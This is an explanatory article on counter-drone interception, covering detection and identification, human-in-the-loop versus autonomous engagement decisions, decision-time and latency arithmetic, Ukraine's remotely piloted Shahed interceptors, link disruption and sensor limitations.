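# Counter-drone nets and automated interception: when a defence must decide and fire without a human operator

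## What it means to intercept a drone, and where a human can sit in the process

Counter-drone defence means finding an unwanted drone and stopping it before it completes its mission. A defender can jam or take over the drone's signals, which specialists call soft kill. The defender can also damage or catch the drone itself with a bullet, a net, a laser or another drone, which is called hard kill or physical interception. A small attack drone may strike only seconds after a sensor detects it, so armies have given machines part of the work of choosing a target and firing at it, though how much of that work machines should do is still in dispute.

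A demonstration on a Florida test range in September 2025 followed the usual course of an interception. U.S. Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, had brought a portable defence kit made by the arms company Anduril to Santa Rosa Island, part of Eglin Air Force Base. The kit's sensor trailer detected and tracked a drone playing the attacker, then a small interceptor drone named Anvil took off and knocked the attacker out of the sky, as Stewart recounts in *Falcon Peak highlights need to counter UAS threat*. This account mentions no people between the sensor and the collision, so finding where they fit means going through the steps one at a time.

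Detection happens when a sensor registers something in the air. The kit's trailer carries a radar and a thermal camera on a turning mount, and a separate infrared unit watches the full circle around the site, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *USNORTHCOM's Counter-UAS Fly-Away Kit Achieves Operational Certification*. One reading gives only a position. Tracking combines many readings into a track, a running estimate of the object's position and speed, which an interceptor needs to steer toward the object.

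Identification establishes what the object is and who owns it. The U.S. Army field manual *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023) describes two methods. Positive identification relies on the object's own features, such as its shape on camera or its electronic signature. Procedural identification relies on behaviour, so an aircraft flying at the wrong height, in the wrong place or at the wrong time is suspect whatever it looks like. The Army prefers positive identification and expects units to combine the two. The manual also warns that both sides may fly the same model, in which case even a perfect image does not show who owns the drone.

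A person or a machine then has to decide whether to engage the target and by what method. The manual treats these as two decisions and includes assigning the target to a particular interceptor in the second. With the Anduril kit, operators choose the method in a control program called Lattice. Army Recognition reports that they start with radio disruption and move up to Anvil if necessary.

Engagement is the use of the chosen weapon or net against the one chosen target. The steps do not always happen in strict order, because an interceptor can be launched before anyone is sure what the target is. Polygon Journal's *U.S. Steps Closer to Fielding Autonomous Drone İnterceptor* quotes Anduril's description of Anvil, which flies itself towards a potential threat and sends back video so that a human can identify it. A gun crew does not have this option, because a bullet cannot be used to inspect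 a target.

The last step is to assess whether the interception worked. Under the Army manual, other sensors and weapons keep tracking the target during the engagement in case the first shot misses and another attempt is needed. A downed drone may still carry live explosive, so soldiers first examine it through optics from a safe distance.

The whole sequence can go smoothly in an exercise. *USNORTHCOM counter-small UAS fly-away kit attains operational certification* (Ingle, 2025) reports that a team of 11 engaged more than 100 targets over several days at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota in October 2025, about a month after first seeing the equipment. Real intruders are harder to stop. General Gregory Guillot, who heads Northern Command, told the Senate in March 2026 that US forces were defeating about a quarter of the drones they detected over military installations. A year earlier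 they had defeated almost none, according to Army Times' *US countered drone threat over 'strategic' installation*.

### Three kinds of attacker

The slowest of the common threats is the commercial quadcopter, a four-rotor camera drone that hobbyists and film crews buy. Small drones like this typically fly at 20 to 45 miles per hour (roughly 30 to 70 kilometres per hour), 100 to 500 feet up, for 15 to 40 minutes, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems*, which summarises a handbook that the Pentagon's counter-drone task force released in July 2026. The Army manual puts the DJI Mavic, a popular Chinese model, in its lightest group, for drones of up to 20 pounds (9 kilograms). Soldiers use quadcopters to watch, direct artillery and drop small munitions.

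A first-person-view drone, or FPV, is usually also a multirotor, but its pilot wears goggles that show live video from the nose and flies the drone into the target. A typical FPV falls under the same 20-pound limit and the group's speed limit of 100 knots (185 kilometres per hour), though it flies much faster than a camera drone on a survey. It is also cheap enough to be expendable. The handbook cites figures showing that only 20 to 40 per cent of Ukrainian FPVs hit their targets, but that they still accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian systems damaged or destroyed.

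The Shahed-type drone is a propeller-driven, one-way attack aircraft with a wingspan of about two and a half metres. Iran designed it, and Russia also builds it. The handbook places the Shahed-136 in a medium class that flies at 70 to 140 miles per hour (about 110 to 225 kilometres per hour). That class also includes the Turkish TB2, a reusable aircraft that fires guided weapons, so the class's figures for altitude and endurance are a poor guide to the Shahed. By the handbook's count, Shahed-136 strikes made up 66 per cent of Iran's counterattack operations in the first ten days of the war that began in February 2026.

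Propellers limit how fast drones can fly, and Russia has begun to exceed that limit by fitting jet engines. Faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026) in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*.

### Why jamming is no longer enough

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone receives on, which drowns out the pilot's commands without damaging the aircraft. An ordinary camera drone that loses its pilot will usually hover, land or fly home, and any of these is acceptable to the defender. Jamming works only while the drone needs the radio link to its pilot.

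Many drones can fly in radio silence along a route loaded before take-off. If they follow it by satellite navigation, they still rely on satellite signals, so DroneXL (2026) slightly overstates the case with "No signal, nothing to jam." The Army manual lists both GPS jamming and GPS spoofing (feeding the receiver a false position) among the nonphysical methods. But it also notes that advanced drones carry inertial navigation as a backup, which works out position from the drone's measured accelerations and turns, without any outside signal. The estimate drifts during the flight, but the drift may not matter if the target is large, fixed and a short way off.

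A fibre-optic cable gives the attacker another way to avoid jamming. The pilot still flies the drone by video, but the picture and commands travel through a thin glass fibre that unspools behind the drone. There is no radio link to jam, and jamming GPS has little effect because the pilot steers by eye. The defender also loses a way of detecting the drone, because there are no radio control signals for a receiver to pick up.

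The remaining option is to hit the drone or catch it, and American purchases show a shift toward doing so. The Marine Corps first equipped five of its installations with a counter-drone system that could defeat drones only by non-kinetic means. In March 2026 it tested adding the Anvil interceptor, which destroyed a range of small drones at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, and it plans to have 34 fully equipped installations by fiscal year 2033, according to Marine Corps Systems Command's *PM GBAD successfully demonstrates kinetic interceptor capability* (2026). In January 2026 the Pentagon's task force announced a contract for just two DroneHunter F700s, interceptors that catch a small drone in a tethered net and tow it away, as Scher (2026) reports in *Joint Interagency Task Force announces first Replicator 2 purchase*. Wang, Liu and Song (2020) had already listed capture nets alongside jamming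 in their survey of the field, *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System(s) (C-UAS)*.

Fortem, which makes DroneHunter, argues that jamming can disrupt a stadium's own communications and can fail against an autonomous drone, according to Flying's *DHS Orders Drone-Catching Nets for 2026 World Cup*. Fortem has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells nets, but the Pentagon, which doesn't sell them, also acknowledges in its handbook that jamming can fail against drones that fall back on autonomy.

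Jamming is still useful. Guillot credited a kit like the one at Eglin with defeating drones over a "strategic" US installation in the first hours of the Iran war, and a spokesperson's statement in DefenseScoop's *Flyaway Kit (FAK)* suggests that it used its jammer. Physical methods can also fail. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that in a joint exercise at Eglin in October 2025, which included fibre-optic FPVs, it was sometimes hard to capture drones with nets, and riflemen had trouble hitting them in the dark. The handbook treats physical defeat as a last resort because it carries the greatest risk to whatever is nearby.

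Trade and military writers often sort these weapons into "kinetic" and "non-kinetic", but they disagree on where nets belong. The Army manual counts a net as a physical method, while Cowan's *Fortem Technologies qualifies DroneHunter with FAAD C2* calls DroneHunter's net non-kinetic. By the definition used above, a net is a hard kill even if it brings the drone down gently.

### In, on and out of the loop

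People who write about automated weapons describe the human's position relative to a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each target before the system engages it. With a human on the loop, the system engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and engages targets and nobody can intervene in time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out US policy's own wording for these categories. Under that wording, even a "fire and forget" missile, which guides itself after launch, counts as human in the loop, because a person picked its target.

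The version of DroneHunter that Cowan describes receives orders through the U.S. Army's command software for short-range air defence. Once an operator gives the order, DroneHunter flies off and captures the target by itself, though the operator can call it back on the way. The human is in the loop if that operator has looked at the track, judged it hostile and ordered this particular capture.

Suppose a commander has the software changed so that it sends DroneHunter after any small, slow track that crosses the fence between midnight and five in the morning. If the operator watches the screen and keeps the abort command, the human is on the loop. If the abort command is removed, or the net fires before the operator has worked out what is on the screen, the human is out of the loop. Only the ordered capture with a recall option comes from Cowan's account. The other two arrangements are hypothetical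 and would require new software rules and orders, but the radar, airframe and net would stay the same.

The three labels therefore apply to individual engagements, and the same interceptor could fall under all three in one night as more drones arrive and the operator falls behind. The abort command would stay on the screen throughout, so the number of seconds the operator has to use it matters more than its presence.

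### What "autonomous" can mean

The word "autonomous" causes more confusion than any other in this field, because writers apply it to three separate abilities. A drone may fly to its target without a pilot. A system may choose which target to go after. And a system may decide to fire, in the sense of settling that the engagement will go ahead. (The exact instant at which a net leaves its launcher is a matter of aiming, and belongs with the flying.)

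Two accounts of the same exercise at Minot show how easily these abilities are confused. Mobility Engineering Technology lists the Anvil interceptors as operating "autonomously to detect, track, shadow and mitigate threats", which sounds like all three abilities at once. An official photo caption from that week, in Ingle (2025), *USNORTHCOM C-sUAS Fly-Away Kit Certification*, also calls Anvil autonomous but adds that it acts on a threat "when prompted by an operator". The caption fits better with the Marine Corps description, in which Anvil tracks by itself but intercepts on a human operator's command. As these forces use it, Anvil flies autonomously, but a person decides whether to fire.

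Ukrainian headlines need the same care. In June 2026 Channel 24's *Українські дрони-перехоплювачі вже автономно збивають "Шахеди"* (2026) reported that Ukrainian interceptors were already downing Shaheds autonomously, with 95 per cent of the process automated from launch to destruction. This is a real advance in flying, but KP.UA's *Українські дрони почали самостійно збивати "шахеди"* says the operator still chooses the target, and the part that is not automated includes what lawyers and ethicists argue about. A month later, RBC-Ukraine's *В Україні показали роботу першого повністю автономного перехоплювача дронів* presented LITAVR as the world's first fully autonomous copter-type interceptor, able to take off and catch up with a drone by itself. An interceptor could do both and still wait for a person's approval before each attack.

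Choosing the target and deciding to fire are harder to separate, since a single click often does both. They become distinct steps when there are many drones at once. Software can choose the target by ranking forty tracks by danger and recommending an interceptor for the top one, while the decision to fire formally rests with a person who presses "approve". How much control this gives the person depends on whether they had the time, and any independent information, to disagree with the ranking.

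The Pentagon's handbook would limit machines to routine work such as tracking objects and cueing sensors, and states that AI "does not counter drones. People do." The Pentagon also expects to allow more autonomy in combat than in defending bases at home, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. Drones arrive fastest and in the greatest numbers in combat.

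## How many seconds there are, and what remote control costs

How long a person has to approve an interception depends on a handful of distances and speeds. Take a drone that flies straight at a parked command vehicle, with an interceptor waiting in a box beside it. The defender wants to stop the drone some way out, because a warhead that explodes just above the vehicle may still destroy it. That distance is the intercept range, and the interceptor has to get there no later than the drone does. Before then the system must collect enough sensor readings to confirm a track, and the interceptor must leave its box and fly out. Whatever time remains is available for deciding:

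decision time = (detection range − intercept range) ÷ drone speed − time to confirm the track − launch time − intercept range ÷ interceptor speed

Suppose the drone flies at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), the interceptor averages 40 metres per second, and the two have to meet 300 metres from the vehicle. If a radar detects the drone at 1,500 metres, the drone needs 40 seconds to cover the 1,200 metres to the meeting point. Tracking and launch together take 15 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 7.5, which leaves 17.5 seconds. In that time, an operator can probably look at a camera image and check it against a list of friendly flights if only one drone is coming.

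If the radar detects the same drone at 500 metres, the drone reaches the meeting point in 6.7 seconds and the interceptor still needs 7.5. The interceptor would arrive late even if it took off at the instant of detection, with no time spent on tracking or human approval. Adding the 15 seconds for tracking and launch makes it almost 16 seconds late, before counting any time for a human decision. Removing the human from the decision would therefore not help.

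At these speeds, even a machine that decides instantly is too slow if the radar detects the drone closer than 975 metres. If an operator needs 10 seconds to decide, the operator is fast enough when detection happens beyond 1,275 metres. Automating the decision therefore saves the vehicle only when detection happens in the 300 metres between. The width of that band is the drone's speed multiplied by the operator's deciding time, so faster drones widen it. A defender may still gain more from a better radar than from automation, since each extra 100 metres of detection range adds 3.3 seconds here.

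The results change quickly with speed and detection range, even if the interceptor, the 300-metre intercept range and the 15 seconds for tracking and launch stay fixed:

| Detection range | Drone speed | Drone reaches 300 m after | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 m | 30 m/s | 40.0 s | 17.5 s |
| 1,500 m | 52.8 m/s | 22.7 s | 0.2 s |
| 750 m | 15 m/s | 30.0 s | 7.5 s |
| 750 m | 30 m/s | 15.0 s | −7.5 s |
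| 500 m | 30 m/s | 6.7 s | −15.8 s |

The 750-metre cases come from *BeeHive* (Haldrup, 2026), an Aalborg University master's thesis on a low-cost autonomous interceptor. From that range, a drone at 15 metres per second leaves under 50 seconds to respond, and an FPV at 30 metres per second leaves under 25. These are times to impact, so the whole defence has to fit inside them. Haldrup gives 52.8 metres per second (190 kilometres per hour) as the speed of a racing-class FPV without a payload. A warhead would slow it down, but at higher speeds a comfortable 17.5 seconds can disappear even if the radar stays the same.

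The defender can gain time by letting the drone come closer before intercepting it. Each 100 metres closer adds 5.8 seconds, because the drone has further to fly and the interceptor less. For the drone detected at 500 metres, interception at 100 metres leaves 10.8 seconds for tracking, decision and launch, which is still too little if tracking and launch alone take 15 seconds.

Another way to gain time is to launch first and decide later, as Anduril describes for Anvil. In the 1,500-metre case, the operator could keep studying the target while the interceptor flies out, which extends the time to decide from 17.5 seconds to as much as 25. This works only if the decision can reach the interceptor in flight, over a link that has its own delay.

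### Where the delay comes from

Latency here means the delay between an event at the weapon's location and the operator's response reaching it. Most of the useful measurements come from civilian work on remotely driven cars, robots and camera drones. Engineers measure the video part "glass to glass", from the camera's sensor to the operator's screen. Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, describe a simple rig for this, with a microcontroller connected to a small lamp that the camera films and a light sensor that detects the lamp's light on the screen.

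The camera causes the first delay. At 60 frames a second it takes a picture every 17 milliseconds, so *Low latency communication over commercially available LTE and remote driving* (2022) counts 17 milliseconds for capture. The screen can add a similar delay, because a finished picture stays in memory until the next refresh.

A computer has to compress the video before transmitting it, and careful engineering can shorten this step. In *TeleMultiStream* (2026), a system for controlling robots remotely, a better hardware path cut the average encoding time from 19.9 to 4.0 milliseconds. The complete system had a median delay of 60 to 66 milliseconds from camera to screen, against 82 for an existing system on the same computer and network. *UAV Immersive Video Streaming* (2023) describes a 360-degree video system in which capturing, stitching and encoding took about 80 per cent of the total delay,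 so a faster radio would have made little difference.

*ReDrone5G* (Mehmood, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares video delay over a commercial 5G network in Turkey and a private one in Norway, using flights with the same camera and control equipment. The delay averaged 77.5 milliseconds in Turkey and 43.1 in Norway. These results are a poor guide to how public and private networks compare in general, because the Turkish connection also ran through an encrypted tunnel across the public internet.

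Distance explains little of this delay. The flights in Turkey stayed within 100 metres. In *AirSwarm* (2025), video from a small DJI Tello drone took 174.5 milliseconds over Wi-Fi while the drone hovered 10 metres from the computer. Light in a glass fibre covers 2,000 kilometres in about 10 milliseconds, so a good connection across a continent can be quicker than a poor one over a short distance. Satellite links can also be quick. Uncrewed Systems, a trade magazine, reports that one drone maker gets delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds over Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

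The pilot is usually slower than any of the equipment. Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, recorded the eye movements and stick commands of 21 experienced racing pilots in a simulator. On average, 220 milliseconds passed between a shift of the eyes and the matching command to the drone. These pilots knew the course and looked at each gate well before they reached it, so a pilot surprised by a swerving target would probably take longer. The figure also covers only steering, and working out whether the object on the screen is hostile takes much longer.

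Finally, the command has to travel back. Mehmood and colleagues measured 98 milliseconds in Turkey and 67.5 in Norway between sending a command and receiving its acknowledgement. If the outward journey takes half of that time, the command needs about 49 milliseconds in Turkey and 34 in Norway. Video, pilot and command then add up to roughly 0.35 seconds on the Turkish network and 0.3 on the Norwegian one. Without the pilot's share, both totals would meet the usual target for remote driving, which Cauchi and colleagues put at 100 to 150 milliseconds. But their test car averaged 30 kilometres per hour, and drones fly several times faster.

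### What delay does to aim

A drone that crosses the interceptor's path at 20 metres per second moves 6 metres during a 0.3-second delay. A pilot who steers straight at the drone's image on the screen therefore aims 6 metres behind it.

Prediction removes most of this error. An experienced pilot aims ahead of the target, and software can use the target's track and the known delay to calculate how far ahead to aim. If the target keeps a constant speed and direction, the error disappears.

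A camera image can't show a turn that the target begins after the image is taken. A constant sideways acceleration *a* moves the target by an extra ½*at*² during a delay *t*. At 10 metres per second squared, roughly what a multirotor achieves by banking at 45 degrees, a delay of 0.3 seconds leaves an error of 0.45 metres. The error grows with the square of the delay, so it reaches 1.8 metres at 0.6 seconds and 5 metres at one second. Cutting the delay to 0.15 seconds reduces the error to about 0.11 metres.

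Lange, a developer who tests interceptors, describes a manual interception as steering a device the size of a shoebox into half a square metre. A square of that area is 0.7 metres across, so an interceptor that passes 0.45 metres from the centre of the target may clip the edge or miss. An explosive charge or a net allows a larger error.

A variable delay is harder to correct for than a steady one. Earlier research cited by Cauchi and colleagues found that remote operators tolerate small, stable delays better than variable ones. On the Turkish 5G network the control round trip averaged 98 milliseconds, but about 5 per cent of the time it took 150 or more. If the extra 52 milliseconds all delay the command on its way to the drone, a target crossing at 20 metres per second moves about another metre before the command arrives, more than twice the error from the unexpected turn.

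All this applies to an operator who steers. One who only approves the target loses the same 0.35 seconds, but that is 2 per cent of a 17.5-second decision time. Latency is therefore a good reason to let a machine do the final steering, but a weak reason to let it decide to fire. The stronger argument for automating the decision is that a defence may have hardly any time to decide, or may face several drones at once.

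### Ukraine's remotely piloted interceptors

In 2026 Ukraine began flying interceptors from hundreds of kilometres away, even though distance adds delay. On 24 March Alexander Kamyshin, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, wrote that he had watched pilots destroy a Shahed that morning with a remotely controlled Litavr interceptor (UNITED24 Media, 2026). In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Litavr just intercepted Shahed in way nobody had before*, the military analyst Oleksii Kopytko credits the 190th Training Center of Ukraine's drone forces with the first remote Litavr interceptions. Both the control centre and the launch site need an internet connection. For Kopytko, the advantage is that less-trained people can set out the interceptors while skilled pilots fly them from somewhere safe.

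Wild Hornets was meanwhile introducing a remote-control system called Hornet Vision Ctrl for its Sting interceptor. According to UNITED24 Media, the Bulava drone unit reported on 4 April that its pilot Roman "Hulk" had used a Sting to destroy two Shahed-type drones from 500 kilometres away. The unit's claim came with footage from the interceptor's camera.

The evidence for the better-known figure of 2,000 kilometres is weaker. Wild Hornets wrote in a post of 17 April, reproduced by UNITED24 Media, that a pilot abroad controlled a Sting in northern Ukraine, but the company mentioned no target for that flight and claimed no kill. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Incredible record' — Ukrainian drone manufacturer shows remote control of interceptor*, notes that the company gave neither the date nor the target, though her article contradicts the post by placing the operator in northern Ukraine. Euromaidan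 Press' *Ukraine approves first NATO-standard drone control system* (2026) later described the 2,000-kilometre flights as tests. The demonstration is good evidence that a pilot can fly an interceptor from that distance, but not that anyone has hit a drone that way.

Six days after the post, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced a "confirmed result", the downing of targets from "hundreds and thousands of kilometres" away (Levytska, 2026, *Ukraine introduces remote control of interceptor drones from thousands of kilometres away*). The Bulava unit's report supports "hundreds", but "thousands" exceeds what Wild Hornets itself had claimed. Fedorov also said that more than ten manufacturers had built remote control into their interceptors under a programme started a year earlier by Brave1, the government's defence-technology platform. He presented Ukraine as the first country to use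 the method at scale (Pakhnyuk, 2026, *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says*).

The Financial Times' *Ukraine’s drone pilots hit Russian targets from 500km away* describes who did what during a remote interception. Bohdan Velma, who runs the drone maker Tenebris, and a pilot sat in the basement of a Kyiv apartment building and used a secure internet connection to fly a Bagnet interceptor that was about 200 kilometres away. Two minutes into the flight, the pilot switched off the safety feature to arm the interceptor. Software then marked a Russian drone with a green square and guided the interceptor towards it until the picture cut out. Fragments of the Russian drone fell in a field.

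A person armed the Bagnet, but an onboard system made the final corrections, which are the ones most easily spoiled by delay. Litavr also has an automatic target lock for the "last mile", according to Euromaidan Press. Haldrup lists the Sting among the drones that can finish an attack by themselves after locking on, so software may also have steered the final seconds of the 500-kilometre kills. Any kills made that way are evidence for remote supervision with onboard homing, but only weak evidence that a distant pilot can hit a drone by hand.

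The distances are also less startling given how the signal probably travels. The developers of Hornet Vision Ctrl disclose no technical details, but UNN's *Ukraine demonstrated combat drone control at 2000 km* (2026) describes a relay through ground stations and the internet as likely. Euromaidan Press lists a ground station, an omnidirectional antenna and a separate operator workstation, which fits this design. The interceptor would then need a radio link only to the nearby antenna, and almost all of the pilot's 2,000 kilometres would be covered by the internet, where extra distance adds a few milliseconds. The radio link still limits how far the interceptor can fly from the antenna. In *A 4-watt video link passed Ukraine’s state tests, its maker says*, Vivdych (2026) reports Wild Hornets' estimate that a new 4-watt video link could extend the Sting's radius from 20 to 30 kilometres with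 good line of sight.

Beyond the records, Wild Hornets counted more than 500 targets that pilots had shot down remotely with the system by June 2026, less than three months after it entered service. *New record* (2026) places 168 of them around Odesa and 269 around Kyiv, and reports that some were jet-powered Shaheds. The company later raised its total to more than 600. These are the manufacturer's numbers, and they don't include failed attempts or how far away the pilots were. Many pilots may have been tens rather than hundreds of kilometres away. The totals are also small compared with the more than 33,000 Russian drones that Ukrainian interceptor drones of every kind destroyed in March 2026 alone, according to the figure Levytska cites.

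Ukraine had practical reasons, unrelated to speed, for adopting long-distance piloting. Zelensky said in March that the country was producing more interceptors than it had pilots to fly. Lyuba Shipovich, whose organisation Dignitas supports the use of unmanned vehicles, described to the Financial Times a future in which a few very skilled operators sit underground in Kyiv and choose a box of interceptors according to a Shahed's path. Long-distance piloting also keeps pilots out of reach of Russian strikes. But in April 2026 Ukrainian forces had not yet extended it to the small quadcopters that soldiers fly from a few kilometres away.

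### Long chases and last-second defence

Most of the remote kills with a named target type were of Shahed-type drones, which leave a defender unusually long to decide. Serhii Sternenko, whose foundation supplies Ukrainian forces with drones, told the German broadcaster DW that Shaheds can reach 200 to 300 kilometres per hour. The Sting exceeds 340 kilometres per hour. If a radar detects a Shahed 30 kilometres away, flying at 200 kilometres per hour, and a Sting has to meet it 10 kilometres out, the formula gives a decision time of almost four minutes, with the same 15 seconds allowed for tracking and launch.

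Approaching from behind also helps the pilot. The interceptor can slow down until it gains only 10 metres per second on its target, so it closes just 3 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds. A Shahed holding a straight course is also easy to predict. If the pilot misses, the interceptor is still behind the target and faster than it, so it can try again while its battery lasts. Litavr can fly for up to 15 minutes.

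An interceptor that meets an FPV drone head-on above the command vehicle has none of these advantages. If the drone flies at 30 metres per second and the interceptor at 40, the gap between them shrinks by 21 metres in 0.3 seconds. The attacking pilot may swerve at any moment. If the interceptor misses 300 metres from the vehicle, the drone reaches the vehicle 10 seconds later, and the interceptor has to turn round and catch up before it can try again.

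Soldiers find the last moments of an interception difficult even at a test range. In July 2026 the U.S. Army's 75th Ranger Regiment tested a quadcopter interceptor called Bumblebee V2 at Fort Benning, Georgia. Sergeant Major Kellen Rowley of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said that changing speed in the final phase was the hardest part for any operator to master, according to Janes' *Special Report* (2026). The maker had therefore automated most of the speed control. Even so, Janes saw Bumblebees miss on several close passes before they hit, and saw one lose its lock at low altitude, where the software has trouble distinguishing a drone from trees.

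Jet engines make the Shahed a much less forgiving target. Lange calculates that when a Geran-4, a Russian jet-powered drone of the Shahed family, cruises at 400 kilometres per hour, an interceptor flying towards it at 250 closes at a combined 650. That is 180 metres per second, or 54 metres in 0.3 seconds. To catch it from behind, an interceptor would have to hold more than 500 kilometres per hour for longer than a minute or two. Lange concluded that no mass-produced interceptor drone solved the problem. Ukrainian results have since weakened that conclusion. Some air defence units reported stopping around 80 per cent of jet drones by late October, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026). The figure may include kills by missiles and aircraft, so it is hard to tell how often a remote pilot was responsible.

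### When the link fails

A connection through the internet or a satellite depends on whoever runs it. On the night of 14 October 2026, SpaceX restricted the Ukrainian military's satellite connections without warning, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). The restriction was a speed cap on Starshield, the military version of Starlink. Terminals on moving vehicles and aircraft lost their connection above about 160 kilometres per hour, and some lost it at 110 to 120. h.ua's *Білий дім наказав Пентагону обмежити Starshield для ЗСУ* (2026) reports that the cap hampered drones that intercept Shaheds and that Ukrainian forces lost several missions that night.

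Two American officials and one from another Western country told Reuters that the directive came from the White House. But Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, denied on 20 October that Washington had given any such order, as h.ua's *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті* (2026) reports.

Scott's *SpaceX Starshield Speed Restrictions Threaten Ukraine's Drone Defense Operations* (2026) reports Kyiv's warning that the Starshield speed cap could severely hamper its ability to intercept attack drones. Ukraine's interception rate against jet drones fell only from 77 to about 74 per cent, according to an Institute for the Study of War count reported in The New Voice of Ukraine's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026). One likely reason is that a speed cap doesn't affect a stationary terminal beside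 the launch box, and the interceptor communicates with the ground by ordinary radio. Guns and missiles, which also count towards such rates, don't need a satellite terminal on a fast aircraft.

Jamming attacks the ordinary radio link instead. Haldrup cites figures showing that 40 to 60 per cent of radio-controlled FPVs lost control in the most heavily jammed areas in 2025, and reports that in some places around Bakhmut Ukrainian pilots could not fly beyond 500 metres. A fibre-optic cable protects an interceptor from jamming, just as it protects an attacking drone. But its weight makes the interceptor less agile, and the cable can snap in a sharp turn, which a fast target may well force.

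If jamming cuts the radio link before the interceptor has locked on, the pilot can no longer steer it and the interception will normally fail. If the interceptor has already locked on and can home in by itself, it continues to the target, and the operator cannot call it back even if the last image received showed that the target was friendly.

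## Finding a drone and deciding what it is

A defender can use the time before impact only after a sensor has detected the drone, and sometimes detection comes too late or not at all. Haldrup cites an estimate that late or failed detection caused interceptions to fail in roughly 20 to 30 per cent of large-scale drone attacks in 2025. Defenders look for drones with radar, radio receivers, microphones and cameras. Each fails in different conditions, so most systems combine several.

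### Radar

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echo from an object. The echo's delay gives the object's distance, and the change in its frequency, the Doppler shift, gives how fast the object is approaching or receding. Radar works in darkness and fog, and it can detect a drone that transmits nothing.

The strength of the echo depends on the object's radar cross-section, a measure in square metres of how large it appears on radar. *Modular Performance Analysis of a Cascaded TDM-MIMO FMCW Radar* gives average values for very small drones equivalent to 0.003 to 0.1 square metres. The waves spread out on the way to the drone and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. A drone with a tenth of another's cross-section has to come 44 per cent closer before the same radar detects it.

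*Radar UAV/Bird Trajectory Feature Classification Based on TCN-Transformer* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a military counter-drone radar with a range of at least 2 kilometres against a target of 0.01 square metres. By the fourth-power rule, its range is at least 1.5 kilometres for the smallest of these drones. Other radars have trouble at shorter distances. *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection* (Dickerson, Kearney and colleagues, 2025) tracked a six-rotor drone with a commercial radar from Fortem, whose position errors rose sharply beyond about 800 metres.

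These ranges assume a clear view. Small drones usually fly so low that echoes from buildings, trees and power lines, called clutter, can swamp the drone's echo. A radar can suppress clutter by filtering out whatever barely moves, but the filter also weakens the echo of a hovering drone.

A bigger radar doesn't solve this. *UAV and UFB Detection Capability of an L-Band Long-Range Air Surveillance Radar* (Braun and Hegyi, 2026) assesses the RAT-31DL, an air-defence radar that several NATO countries use. Its listed range is 470 kilometres, but even with the antenna 30 metres above the ground, the Earth's curvature hides a drone flying at 60 metres if it is more than about 55 kilometres away. The radar's beam may also pass above drones that are much closer.

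Radar can also confuse birds with small drones. *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) notes that their radar cross-sections are similar. A drone's spinning propellers can help distinguish it, because they add rapid frequency shifts to the echo, known as a micro-Doppler signature, and flapping wings produce a different pattern. Reading the signature requires a strong echo and a long observation time, which a cheap long-range radar may not get.

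*Detection of sUAS in Urban Environments using Multi-Antenna Micro-Doppler Radar* (2026) reports that one such system recognised 87 per cent of drones, and that 81 per cent of the objects it labelled as drones were drones. With a clear line of sight, the detection rate ranged from 97 per cent for the easiest of five drone models to 60 per cent for the smallest, which had plastic propellers.

### Radio receivers

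A radio receiver picks up the signals between a drone and its pilot. It costs relatively little, works in any weather and can locate the pilot as well as the drone, according to *Intelligent Counter-UAV Threat Detection Using Hierarchical Fuzzy Decision-Making and Sensor Fusion* (Arapoglou, Zacharia and Papoutsidakis, 2025). Software then compares the signals with known drone signatures, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Guide for the Science of Counter UAS Operations*. It may therefore fail to recognise a new model until someone adds that model's signature.

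Several receivers with synchronised clocks can work out a transmitter's position from the differences in when its signal reaches each of them. The receivers Dickerson and colleagues used can do this within a radius of roughly 2 kilometres. They produced a position about every 4 seconds, compared with every quarter of a second for the radar. The raw positions were wrong by an average of 472 metres.

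Home Wi-Fi networks use the same frequency bands as many drones and can cause false alarms in cities. Radio receivers cannot detect drones that emit no radio signals. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, considers radar and microphones the best options for detecting drones controlled through fibre-optic cables.

A receiver can also report a drone that isn't there. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026) describes a detector with a balanced accuracy of 99.2 per cent (the average of its success rates with and without a drone). That figure was misleading because the test left out the case most likely to fool the detector, a handheld controller switched on without its drone. In that case, the detector reported a drone in 30 of 60 scans. Across all three drone models, training on controller-only scans and setting a limit on false reports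 cut those reports from 35 to 5 per cent. But the share of real drones detected fell from 90 to 40 per cent, and the system left 42 per cent of scans undecided. The researchers recorded everything indoors from about 2 metres away, so the exact rates may not apply outdoors.

### Microphones

Propellers and motors make a distinctive sound, which a microphone can pick up even if the drone sends no radio signals or is hidden behind trees. Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026), in *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation*, trained software to judge whether each second of sound contained a drone. They set its threshold so that 1 per cent of drone-free seconds would trigger a false alarm. At that setting, the best versions detected about 99 per cent of drone sounds within 50 metres and 52 to 58 per cent at 100 to 150 metres. Beyond 200 metres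 they detected almost nothing.

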